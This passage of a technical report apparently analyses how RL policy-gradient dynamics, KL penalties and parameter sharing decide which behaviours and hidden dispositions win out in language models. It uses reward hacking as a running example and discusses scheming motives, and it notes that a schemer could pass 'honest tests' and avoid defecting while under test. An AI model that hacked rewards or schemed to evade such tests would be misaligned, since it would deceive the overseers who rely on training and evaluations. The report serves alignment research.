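Rad and colleagues derive the same equation differently. At each step, they choose the new policy that maximises average reward minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the *current* policy, where η is the step size. The solution multiplies each current probability by exp(ηrᵢ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This rule is called multiplicative weights, and *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives it as the natural gradient update for a softmax policy.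 As η shrinks, the policy's path approaches replicator dynamics.

Under either derivation, the log-ratio of two behaviours changes at a rate that depends only on their rewards:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

Equally rewarded behaviours keep their starting ratio. When the policy that starts with A at 12%, B at 8% and failure at 80% has reduced failure to 1%, A is at 59.4% and B at 39.6%, whereas the plain gradient gives 88.5% and 10.5%. Sampling noise can still shift the ratio, but the average update no longer favours the more common behaviour.

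A better-paid behaviour gains from the first update, however rare it is. If a share e of attempts are hacks, the rest are honest and the reward gap is d, hacks reach half of all attempts after

T = ln((1 − e)/e) / d

With a gap of 0.2, this takes about 23 units of training time from a starting probability of 1% and 35 from 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting probability adds 11.5 units, whereas under the plain gradient it multiplies the time by about ten. The two algorithms take steps of different sizes, so we can compare how their training times grow but not the times themselves.

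Under replicator dynamics, an honest lead over hacking also stops growing early in training. For the policy that starts with 90% failure, 9% honesty and 1% hacking, the average reward is 0.8 for honest attempts and 1 for hacks. Under the plain gradient, honesty reaches 99.5% before hacking begins to catch up. Under replicator dynamics, honesty peaks at 69%, when hacking is at 25%, and the two are equal after 11 units of time. Removing the rich-get-richer effect therefore removes most of the protection that a good start gives against a hack with a higher reward.

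These figures assume exact gradients. With sampled rewards, the natural gradient can instead commit permanently to whatever it happens to try first.

Ordinary GRPO keeps the factor pᵢ. Rad and colleagues show that clipping leaves the average direction unchanged when steps are much smaller than the clipping threshold, even though it resembles a penalty for leaving the current policy. They call their step-penalised version "GRPO with KL regularization", which can be confusing because the KL penalty in GRPO recipes usually measures distance from a fixed policy rather than the current one.

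### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

A penalty on each step can't stop a policy from travelling a long way, because the policy it is measured from moves too. A reference penalty always measures the distance from the same policy, usually the start. Write sᵢ for the starting probability of behaviour *i* and b for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − b Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/sᵢ)

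At the optimum, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't improve the total, so rᵢ − b log(pᵢ/sᵢ) must be the same for every behaviour. Rearranging gives

pᵢ ∝ sᵢ exp(rᵢ/b)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this formula and describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by reward. Training never removes the starting policy's influence, but a large reward difference or a small b can outweigh it. The table shows the optimum for a policy that never fails, when hacking earns 0.2 more reward than honesty.

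| Penalty strength b | Factor by which the odds of hacking rise | Hacking at the optimum, from 1% | Hacking at the optimum, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

As b falls, the optimal policy shifts abruptly toward hacking. Starting from 1%, hacking makes up half of the optimal policy when b is about 0.044. Making hacks ten times rarer at the start lowers that value only to 0.029. At 0.005, the weight in the typical configuration quoted earlier, the optimum is almost entirely hacking from either start, so a penalty this weak can delay hacking but can't prevent it.

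When two behaviours earn the same reward, they have the same exponential factor, so the optimum keeps their starting ratio. With exact gradients, a reference penalty would therefore eventually undo the rich-get-richer effect, but very slowly. Once failures are negligible, the difference between the log-ratio and its starting value shrinks at a relative rate of 2b times the product of the two probabilities. With b at 0.005 and probabilities near 60% and 40%, halving the difference takes about 290 units of training time, or 2,900 updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

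The KL penalty does little to stop a policy from dropping a behaviour. It uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights each behaviour by its probability in the *new* policy, so a behaviour that has disappeared contributes nothing. If a policy goes from 60% A and 40% B to A alone, the divergence is 0.51, and at a weight of 0.005 the penalty is less than 0.003 points of reward. The forward divergence, which weights behaviours by their starting probabilities, would grow without limit as B disappeared. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during language-model training and attributes a loss of performance under the standard penalty to this asymmetry, which let the model collapse onto a few "shortcut" modes with little penalty as long as the reference policy also contained them.

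Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that fixed penalties cannot always prevent a policy from collapsing onto one strategy. With a KL penalty, or one based on the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, this happens when the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies, divided by b, exceeds a finite threshold. The optimal policy then gives nearly all its probability to the best strategy. The formula above gives the threshold for a KL penalty with two behaviours. For a hack to go from 1% to 99%, the gap divided by b must be at least 9.2, so with a gap of 0.2, a penalty strength below about 0.022 is too weak to prevent the collapse.

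Despite the theorem, a strong enough reference penalty still keeps the strategies mixed for any given gap, and with no gap the KL optimum keeps the starting split exactly. But Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training on two families of language models, both with and without KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties. They argue that RL concentrates on one strategy per problem until the model has too few strategies left to stay accurate. A bandit that concentrates on a *correct* answer loses no accuracy, so if they are right, the drop must depend on something the bandit model leaves out.

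Another option is to adjust the penalty strength b during training. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes how the first work on training language models with human feedback chose a target divergence and raised or lowered the penalty to stay near it. This limits how far the policy can move, however large the reward gap, but the policy also has to move to learn anything useful. Raising success from 20% to 99% takes a divergence of at least 1.54 and raising hacking from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.61, so a limit that allows the first change comes close to allowing the second.

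A strong fixed penalty has a similar drawback. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* tested six penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, where the starting policy already gave varied correct answers, the strongest penalty preserved that variety and pass@8 was 82.5%. On the MathIR task, the same strength limited pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method without the penalty. Rad and colleagues also show that no penalty strength can compensate for a grader that passes wrong answers more often than right ones, because the policy still settles with more wrong answers than the reference.

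According to Lambert, developers of recent coding and tool-using agents have largely given up the reference penalty. GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained with neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered reward, so their final recipe sets it to zero. These recipes instead limit how far the model being trained can drift from the slightly older copy that generated the samples, which helps keep training stable but doesn't tie the model to its starting policy.

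### When behaviours share parameters

So far, every behaviour has had its own logit, but the answers of a real network share parameters, so updating on one answer can change the probability of another. Huang and colleagues measure this effect with a *coupling kernel*, which is the inner product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. Updating on answer *j* changes the log-probability of answer *i* by about the learning rate times *j*'s advantage times this inner product. Rewarding one answer therefore makes the other more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

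Coupling can reverse the rich-get-richer effect. In the nested-list example, suppose 12% of attempts initially use working recursion, 8% use the loop, and the remaining 80% use recursion with a bug. Each of the three has its own parameter, and working and buggy recursion also share one that represents a general tendency to try recursion.

Under the full gradient, working recursion raises the shared parameter at a rate of 0.096, while broken recursion lowers it at a rate of 0.16. The net effect is −0.064. Working recursion's own parameter rises at 0.096, so its logit rises at only 0.032, half the rate of the loop's. In general, the logarithm of the ratio of working recursion to the loop changes at the rate

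(1 − V)(p_recursion − 2p_loop)

Recursion and the loop earn the same reward when they work, but recursion's failures count against it, so it now needs to be more than twice as likely as the loop to extend its lead. It is only one and a half times as likely, so its lead shrinks from the first update and the loop eventually overtakes it. With independent logits, recursion would have kept its lead.

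Parameter sharing also affects replicator dynamics. The update in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* corrects for the softmax but still uses the ordinary gradient to change the network's parameters. In the same example, this update at first raises the probability of working recursion relative to that of the loop, although the ratio between them would stay constant if their logits were independent.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of how strong the coupling is in practice. They generated correct solutions to mathematics problems with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and had another model label the method used in each. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more positively coupled than pairs that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively coupled. This supports treating each method as a separate arm when comparing successes, but it doesn't cover coupling between successes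 and failures, which determines the winner in the recursion example.

### "RL's Razor"

Even without a penalty, RL usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that reaches the same score. *RL's Razor* trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, it compared many RL and SFT runs with different settings. As performance on the new task improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost constant under RL but fell under SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

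The best predictor of how much a model forgot was the forward KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small network that could be trained to convergence. That network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any output digit of the right parity counted as correct, so there were many perfect policies at different distances from the original. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from ending up close to the original model, which SFT can also do with suitable data.

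A comparison of four algorithms on the science task indicates that RL ends up close to the starting policy because it trains on the model's own answers. Two of the algorithms trained on the model's current answers, and two on answers from outside. In each pair, only one algorithm also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers forgot less, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. It found that SFT could forget much less if the model generated new training answers at every epoch, but that answers generated only once, by the initial model, were not enough.

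*RL's Razor* also offers a proof that policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting policy. For a softmax over a few behaviours, this appears to contradict the rich-get-richer effect. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the closest policy for any given success rate. That policy keeps the starting ratios among the successful behaviours, whereas the plain gradient makes them more extreme.

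The difference arises because the proof requires each update to move the policy all the way to its current distribution over successful answers, or to miss it by errors that have a finite sum. A plain gradient step moves the policy only a small part of the way, leaving an error roughly equal to the failure rate. That rate eventually falls as 1/(2t), so the sum of the errors grows without limit. *RL's Razor* itself cautions that neural networks may not meet another of the proof's conditions, so training may not reach the closest policy exactly.

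The principle can still hold approximately. Starting from 12% A, 8% B and 80% failure, the closest policy with 1% failure is at a divergence of 1.54. The plain gradient reaches 1% failure at 1.75, fairly near that minimum, even though A's lead over B has grown a lot. A policy that used only B would be at 2.45. A small overall divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept the balance between two equally rewarded habits. The benchmarks in these experiments also tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, not whether a model still had the same motives.

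### Changing the split among correct answers

Researchers have changed the objective to help a model keep several ways of solving a problem. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* adds a penalty, with strength τ, for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers. In practice, the method keeps the total advantage of the correct attempts in a group the same but gives a larger share to those the model was less likely to produce.

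Suppose a group contains three correct loops and two correct recursions, and the model's probabilities for them are also in the ratio 3 to 2. GRPO gives loops 60% of the push and recursions 40%. With τ at 1, each method gets half, and with τ at 0.5 the split is 55 to 45. In the small softmax model, any value below 1 therefore slows the more common method's gain without reversing it. The objective's exact gradient is stronger and would start to even out the split once the success rate passed 1 − τ. The practical rule also has no effect on groups where every attempt succeeds.

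The paper trained three language models on about 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, with penalty | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

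Correct solutions also became more varied. The average share of a solution's equations that appeared in no other correct solution rose from 18.2% to 21.5%. The extra computation was negligible, but the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) fell by two percentage points. Training directly for pass@k lowered that model's pass@1 much further, to 35.1%, with a pass@64 of 77.9%. A general bonus for randomness barely changed the model's pass@64, perhaps because it also rewards variety among wrong answers.

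Other remedies change the samples or the rewards. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* replays correct solutions that the model found earlier in training, so it can't help with a method the model has never used successfully. Huang and colleagues have another model suggest several methods for each problem in advance, then balance the trained model's progress across them. Their approach beat the best alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points, but it depends on being able to name the methods beforehand.

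*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. If the algorithm treats that probability as a constant when it computes the gradient, behaviour *i*'s logit changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ. This rate is zero for every behaviour when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Two equally good methods would therefore end up equally likely, whatever their starting probabilities. But with rewards of 0.8 for honesty, 1 for hacking and 0 for failure, the policy would settle at 44% honesty and 56% hacking, even if it started out almost always honest.

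The uniformity penalty carries the same risk, since "correct" means only that the grader accepted the answer. If an honest method and a hack both pass, the penalty favours whichever is rarer, so it would make hacking more common again if a developer had made it rare before RL. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* contrasts its method with LAD, which is meant to preserve the previous policy's proportions among correct answers. Preserving those proportions would keep a 99-to-1 preference for honesty over an equally rewarded hack.

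## When reward cannot tell motives apart

Two models can write the same code for different reasons, one to help the user and the other to get a high score. A grader that runs tests gives both the same reward. A careful reviewer could distinguish an honest solution from a hack because the code differs, but reading identical code would not reveal the different motives. They become visible only later, when helping the user and scoring well require different actions.

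*What Broke & Why* describes a mild case in search agents. An agent that looks up its answers can be as accurate as one that guesses from memory, but only the first does well on facts it hasn't memorised. A developer could also reward searching, but the model could then earn reward without answering correctly. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) notes that when the reward leaves something unspecified, what gets rewarded depends on the behaviours in the training data and the policy's biases.

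### A softmax over dispositions

The last of Geodesic's three toy models applies the softmax to hidden *dispositions* instead of actions. Geodesic calls these dispositions cognitive patterns, meaning competing desires, drives or motivations. Formally, each is a conditional policy, with one set of action probabilities for training tasks and another for new situations. Geodesic uses three dispositions, which these success rates illustrate.

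| Disposition | Success in training | Success in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 90% |
| Misaligned | 90% | 10% |
| Ineffective | 10% | 10% |

Write q_c for the weight of disposition *c* and P(a|c) for the probability that it takes action *a* in training. The model takes action *a* with probability Σ_c q_c P(a|c), so its average reward is

V = Σₐ rₐ Σ_c q_c P(a|c) = Σ_c q_c R_c, where R_c = Σₐ P(a|c) rₐ

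R_c is the disposition's *effective reward*, the average reward it would earn in training if it controlled every action. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the effective rewards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average reward has the same form as in the bandit, with dispositions as the arms. Each logit therefore moves at the rate q_c(R_c − V), which does not depend on success in new situations.

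The aligned and misaligned dispositions are therefore rewarded equally, and whichever starts out more likely increases its lead, as proved earlier. The best and worst rewards differ by 0.8 instead of 1, so training follows the same path as before but takes 1.25 times as long. The table compares three starting policies, each with an ineffective share of 80%, at the point where training has reduced that share to 1%.

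| Aligned and misaligned at start | Success in training, before and after | Success in new situations, before and after | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 8% | 26% → 89% | 20% → 81% | 84 |
| 10% and 10% | 26% → 89% | 18% → 50% | 96 |
| 8% and 12% | 26% → 89% | 16% → 18% | 84 |

Geodesic ran three similar simulations and describes their training curves as indistinguishable. Only the run that started with more of the aligned disposition behaved well in new situations. Runs whose starting mixes are mirror images have exactly the same training curve. A run that starts with an even split learns slightly more slowly, as in the bandit, but the difference is small until success is close to its ceiling.

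A developer who tested the models before RL would also struggle to tell them apart. In new situations, the first and last starting models differ by only about three percentage points before training and by more than 60 after it. Reliably detecting the initial gap would take over 2,000 test attempts per model.

Geodesic simulated this case only with exact gradients. With sampled attempts, chance has a smaller role than in the ordinary bandit, because a sample doesn't reveal which disposition produced it. The policy gradient divides the credit according to how likely each disposition was to have produced the action, so the logit of disposition *c* changes in proportion to

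advantage × [P(c|a) − q_c]

where P(c|a) is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that *c* was responsible for action *a*. The aligned and misaligned dispositions give every training action the same probability. If they start equally likely, each sample changes both logits by the same amount, and no run of luck can separate them.

That changes if a disposition shows in the output, such as in a name or a line of written reasoning, because training then strengthens that text along with the answer. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, every training response ended in an honest answer, yet the model learned to hack more often. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. But most traces looked innocent, so explicit statements of motive may not account for the whole effect.

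### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that behave like such a mixture. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, and multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions in the two sets were otherwise identical.

The researchers then invented two characters. Alice answers correctly on set A and refuses on set B, and Bob does the reverse. Every reply starts with the character's name, followed by a letter as an answer or a zero as a refusal. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 transcripts, which combined each of 375 questions with both labels and both characters. Afterwards the model replied as Alice and as Bob about equally often. When the researchers supplied the name, the model followed that character's rule.

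Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions, all from set A. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name. Alice's share rose to 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on set A, close to the original model's 0.65, and fell from 0.40 to zero on set B. Since both sets contain the same questions, the model had not lost the knowledge it needed for set B. When they trained on set B instead, Bob became the dominant name and accuracy on set A fell to zero.

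Doubling Alice's share should double accuracy on set A, but accuracy rose by only about half. The researchers traced this to how they measured accuracy. They always took the model's most likely next token, which magnified small imbalances in the mixture. In a preliminary test with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

Unlike in Geodesic's model, the reward in this experiment distinguishes the two policies. Alice earns about 0.6 per question on set A and Bob earns nothing, so Alice should win under most algorithms and from most starting shares. The result supports the idea that RL selects whole policies, including how they behave on tasks outside training. It is much weaker evidence for amplification between policies that earn equal reward.

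### Twenty policies and four years

A larger version had six labels, A to F, and twenty policies. Each policy answered questions with three of the labels, refused the rest, and was named after the three it answered. The researchers applied RL to A, D and F. Only ADF answered all three, nine policies answered two of them, nine answered one, and BCE answered none. No policy dominated after fine-tuning, but RL then raised ADF's share to 1. Accuracy was roughly 60% on the three trained labels and zero on the others.

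Again there was a single best policy. The same model could test amplification if researchers trained it only on A and D, because ABD, ACD, ADE and ADF would then earn equal reward. Researchers could tell which of them took over only by looking at the four untrained labels.

In another version, the labels were years from 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cut-off year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones, and the fine-tuning data strongly favoured the 2024 policy. RL on 2025 questions moved the model mostly to the 2025 policy, and further RL on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three policies answers them and changing the mixture of policies could not help. Barzdukas and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, since a developer who keeps retraining on recent tasks may fix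 each failure without preventing the next.

The first of those two RL stages is the closest thing to a comparison of equally rewarded policies in the paper. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions, and they appeared in the fine-tuning data in a ratio of 3 to 1. After RL on 2025 questions, the 2025 policy had 81% of the total, making it at least 4.3 times as likely as the 2026 policy. The softmax model predicts an increase in this ratio, but the result is only weak evidence for the model because the ratio may not have been exactly 3 to 1 when RL began.

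### Do the dispositions stay fixed?

The mixture model assumes that RL changes how often each policy appears but not the policies themselves. Barzdukas and colleagues' additional experiments can be used to check this assumption. They first repeated the Alice and Bob experiment with other language models and got the same result.

| Model | Accuracy on set A, before and after RL | Accuracy on set B, before and after RL |
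|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

RL rewarded these models for answering and never for refusing. The habit of answering didn't spread to set B at all, even though a network could easily have learned to answer everything.

Refusal may be an unusually easy way to fail, so the researchers also tried a version in which each character, on its bad set, gave the letter after the correct one. RL on set A again selected Alice. Accuracy on set B fell from 0.40 to 0.15. It didn't fall to zero because a model has to know the right answer to reliably pick the letter after it.

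Another version had no labels. Alice answered ARC-Easy questions and refused questions from RACE-Middle, a reading-comprehension benchmark, while Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, Bob got 34.3% of the RACE questions right when the researchers supplied his name. A model that replies as Bob half the time should score about 17.2%, and before RL the model did. After RL on RACE alone, it scored 34.3%. RL had made the model always reply as Bob without making Bob better at the task.

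The last version used no names. One policy reasoned in English, answering on set A and refusing on set B, while the other reasoned in Chinese and did the reverse. The reward depended only on the final answer. After RL on set B, the share of Chinese reasoning rose from about 40% to 95% or more on both sets. Multiplying each language's share after RL by its accuracy before RL and adding the results gives a predicted accuracy of 85% on set B and about 5% on set A. Measured accuracy was 87% on set B and 11% on set A, where it varied by about 6 points between runs.

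The policies changed little in these experiments, but the researchers had designed them to be separate, and the RL was short, with at most 500 updates in the two-policy versions. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as existence proofs and don't expect them to closely resemble natural failures. They relaxed the artificial features one at a time but found it difficult to relax them together. Even the language version took several fine-tuning attempts to produce a clean mixture.

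### Characters learned in pretraining

A more natural source of dispositions is the range of people and characters in pretraining text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

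This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes malicious characters more likely. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the same output is evidence only of following instructions, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear.

Marks and colleagues also cite research that found an internal feature controlling much of the bad behaviour in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a character the model could already represent.

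The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as a form of conditioning that only reweights hypotheses about who is speaking, much as Bayes' rule would. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong because, for example, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to have gained new abilities. The researchers also expect that much longer training would give a model more chances to develop goals that don't belong to any persona, though they had not found the persona view less useful during 2025, when developers scaled up such training considerably.

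*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that RL on tasks with checkable answers makes a model's performance depend less on the persona named in the prompt, but can also make the model worse at staying in character. RL might have narrowed the model's range of personas towards one, or the model might have learned to ignore the persona in the prompt. Training with a mix of personas improved scores on PersonaGym, a test of role-playing, by 11.4% over ordinary RL.

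### Goals built up from parts

Training can also create a disposition that wasn't there at the start. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks trained from scratch to find coloured shapes in mazes. Young also wrote the first draft of Geodesic's post.

Brown and Young placed 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Some of the agents had learned to reach only one object, such as a red cross, while others had gone on to train on a second. Their training had never involved a choice between rewarded objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

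Values learned in the first stage often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the agent valued the new feature much less. To predict such effects, Brown and Young represent an agent as ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulate how training changes them. An object's value depends on its features, and training on a goal object raises its value to a fixed target. In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn and the goal's features share the increase equally. The table shows this case for an agent with a target of 4.

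| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The cross shape already provides half of the target when the second stage begins, so "black" gains only 1. The agent ends up valuing the red cross more than the black one, even though its most recent training rewarded only the black one. Given a choice between them, it would choose the red cross about 73% of the time.

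Here training produces a new combination of values instead of selecting an existing policy. The starting point still matters, because later training adds less when a value is already strong. Brown and Young's fitted model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages, even when it had been fitted only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The agents were image-processing networks in simple mazes, each trained with one random seed, and it is unknown how far the same rules apply to language models.

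### Three motives with the same training behaviour

Barzdukas and colleagues call their mechanism a special case of the broader account in Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In that account, a pattern of computation inside a model gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. How likely each pattern is also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "implicit prior", which covers everything other than selection by behaviour.

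Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that can all earn the highest reward.

| Motive | Why it earns reward in training | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The model wants reward, or influence over future behaviour, for its own sake | It keeps doing whatever training would favour |
| Scheming | The model needs to reach deployment to pursue some long-term goal | It tries to gain power |
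| A kludge of narrow motives | Many separate habits together fit the reward | It depends on the habits, and may change little |

Since reward can't be used to distinguish these motives, Mallen and Shlegeris consider how likely each one is under the prior. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which is a reason to expect it. But fitness-seeking or a kludge would be faster because it skips the reasoning about long-term goals, and that makes either more likely. Developers can also make the intended motives more prominent before RL, as a later section discusses.

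They loosely compare the account to Bayesian updating, where the prior is the starting point and selection is the evidence. In a strict Bayesian version, two motives that explain the rewarded behaviour equally well would keep the same ratio of probabilities they started with, as under replicator dynamics. The plain softmax gradient instead widens the gap, so a modest difference in the prior could become large during training.

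Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that strong dependence on early training is a problem for their account. A model that gets caught trying a hack a few times may never try it again, even if a subtler form of the hack would earn more reward. To predict the result, one would have to follow the whole course of training, not just compare how well each motive scores. The toy models in this report do follow that course, but only for a handful of fixed options.

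Developers can also look for evidence outside the training reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", which credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would lead developers to retrain it. But a schemer would refuse too, so this test could miss the most dangerous of the three motives. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motives. None of these selection models includes that process.

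### Why a motive that sometimes defects may lose ground

Scheming may be at a disadvantage in training, because a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims may sometimes act on its real ones. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive would then explain the rewarded actions less well than a faithful one, so the faithful motive might gain weight even if it starts with very little.

Suppose a faithful disposition always complies and earns a reward of 1. A scheming one complies 95% of the time and otherwise defects, earning nothing, so its effective reward is 0.95. If the faithful disposition starts with 1% of the weight, Bayes' rule gives it 1.05% of the credit for each compliant action. That share is slightly larger than its current weight, so rewarding compliance increases its weight.

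How quickly the faithful disposition's weight rises depends on the learning rule. Under strict conditioning, each compliant action would multiply the odds in favour of faithfulness by 1/0.95, so about 90 such actions would raise its weight from 1% to 50%. The softmax gradient also scales each disposition's update by its current weight, so the same change takes about 1,080 units of training time, or 10,800 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. This scaling delays the shift from scheming to the higher-reward faithful disposition, just as it delayed an honest model's shift to a higher-reward hack.

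Mallen and Shlegeris describe a second way scheming might fade. If training only ever requires the model to earn reward, the parts of the model that would make it defect go unused and may gradually disappear, leaving a model that only seeks reward. This can't happen in the mixture model, whose dispositions never change.

Geodesic's argument requires the scheming disposition to defect during training and lose reward for it. Mallen and Shlegeris think a schemer might defect by mistake, because it can't reliably tell a real opportunity from a test. If it made that mistake 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, the faithful disposition would take ten times as long to catch up. If it never made the mistake, it would earn the same reward as the faithful disposition, and whichever started with more weight would increase its lead.

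## Tests on language models with controlled starting points

Barzdukas and colleagues designed their policies and rewards so that one policy would usually earn clearly more reward than the others. Other researchers have controlled what a model learned before RL and then recorded which of its existing behaviors became more common.

Such experiments can test the toy models' prediction that one of the rewarded behaviours should take over. Among behaviours that earn about the same reward, the one most likely at the start should win. A behaviour that earns clearly more should eventually overtake a more common one, provided the model tries it often enough. Geodesic suggests testing this with a habit that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" while reasoning. Researchers would vary how many warm-start transcripts show the habit, then measure how often it appears after RL.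 The published experiments isolate the effect of frequency less well, because the competing behaviours usually differ in accuracy too.

### One format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Most of the training mixes combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that always have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language.

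The team then applied RL on questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. A 150M model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during that pass. For every pretraining mix, one format came to dominate, though it was not always the same one.

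RL sometimes favored a format that was less common at the start. A 150M model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Within one pass, RL made it answer almost only in TinyGSM's format.

The simple model can explain this if we treat each format as one behaviour whose reward is its average accuracy. If there were only two formats, the less accurate one would get a below-average reward, so training would reduce its share however common it was. Here, about 10% of answers used neither format. Even if all of those were wrong, which would favour the more common format, TinyGSM would gain on OpenMathInstruct1 from the first update if, for example, TinyGSM's accuracy were 22% and OpenMathInstruct1's were 20%.

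The result of this calculation depends on what counts as one behaviour. If each format counts as one behaviour, two equally accurate formats would both earn exactly the average, so only chance could separate them. The rich-get-richer effect returns if right and wrong answers in the same format have separate logits, because the right answers then earn more than the average. A real network probably falls between these two cases.

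In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing equal rewards. They pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone, so all its answers had the same format. At first it used both single and double quotation marks around the note at the top of each function, a choice that doesn't affect the result. During RL it settled on one style. The toy models predict this kind of convergence, but the choice of quotation marks could also correlate with other features that do affect accuracy.

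### When neither frequency nor accuracy picks the winner

Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. The starting split between formats was similar, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and overall accuracy dropped. In the 1B model pretrained on all three sets, ordinary language became dominant, although it was the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate.

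| Model and worked problems | Format that won | Most common at start? | Most accurate at start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No | Yes |
| 150M, TinyGSM and 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1B, all three sets | Ordinary language | No | No |

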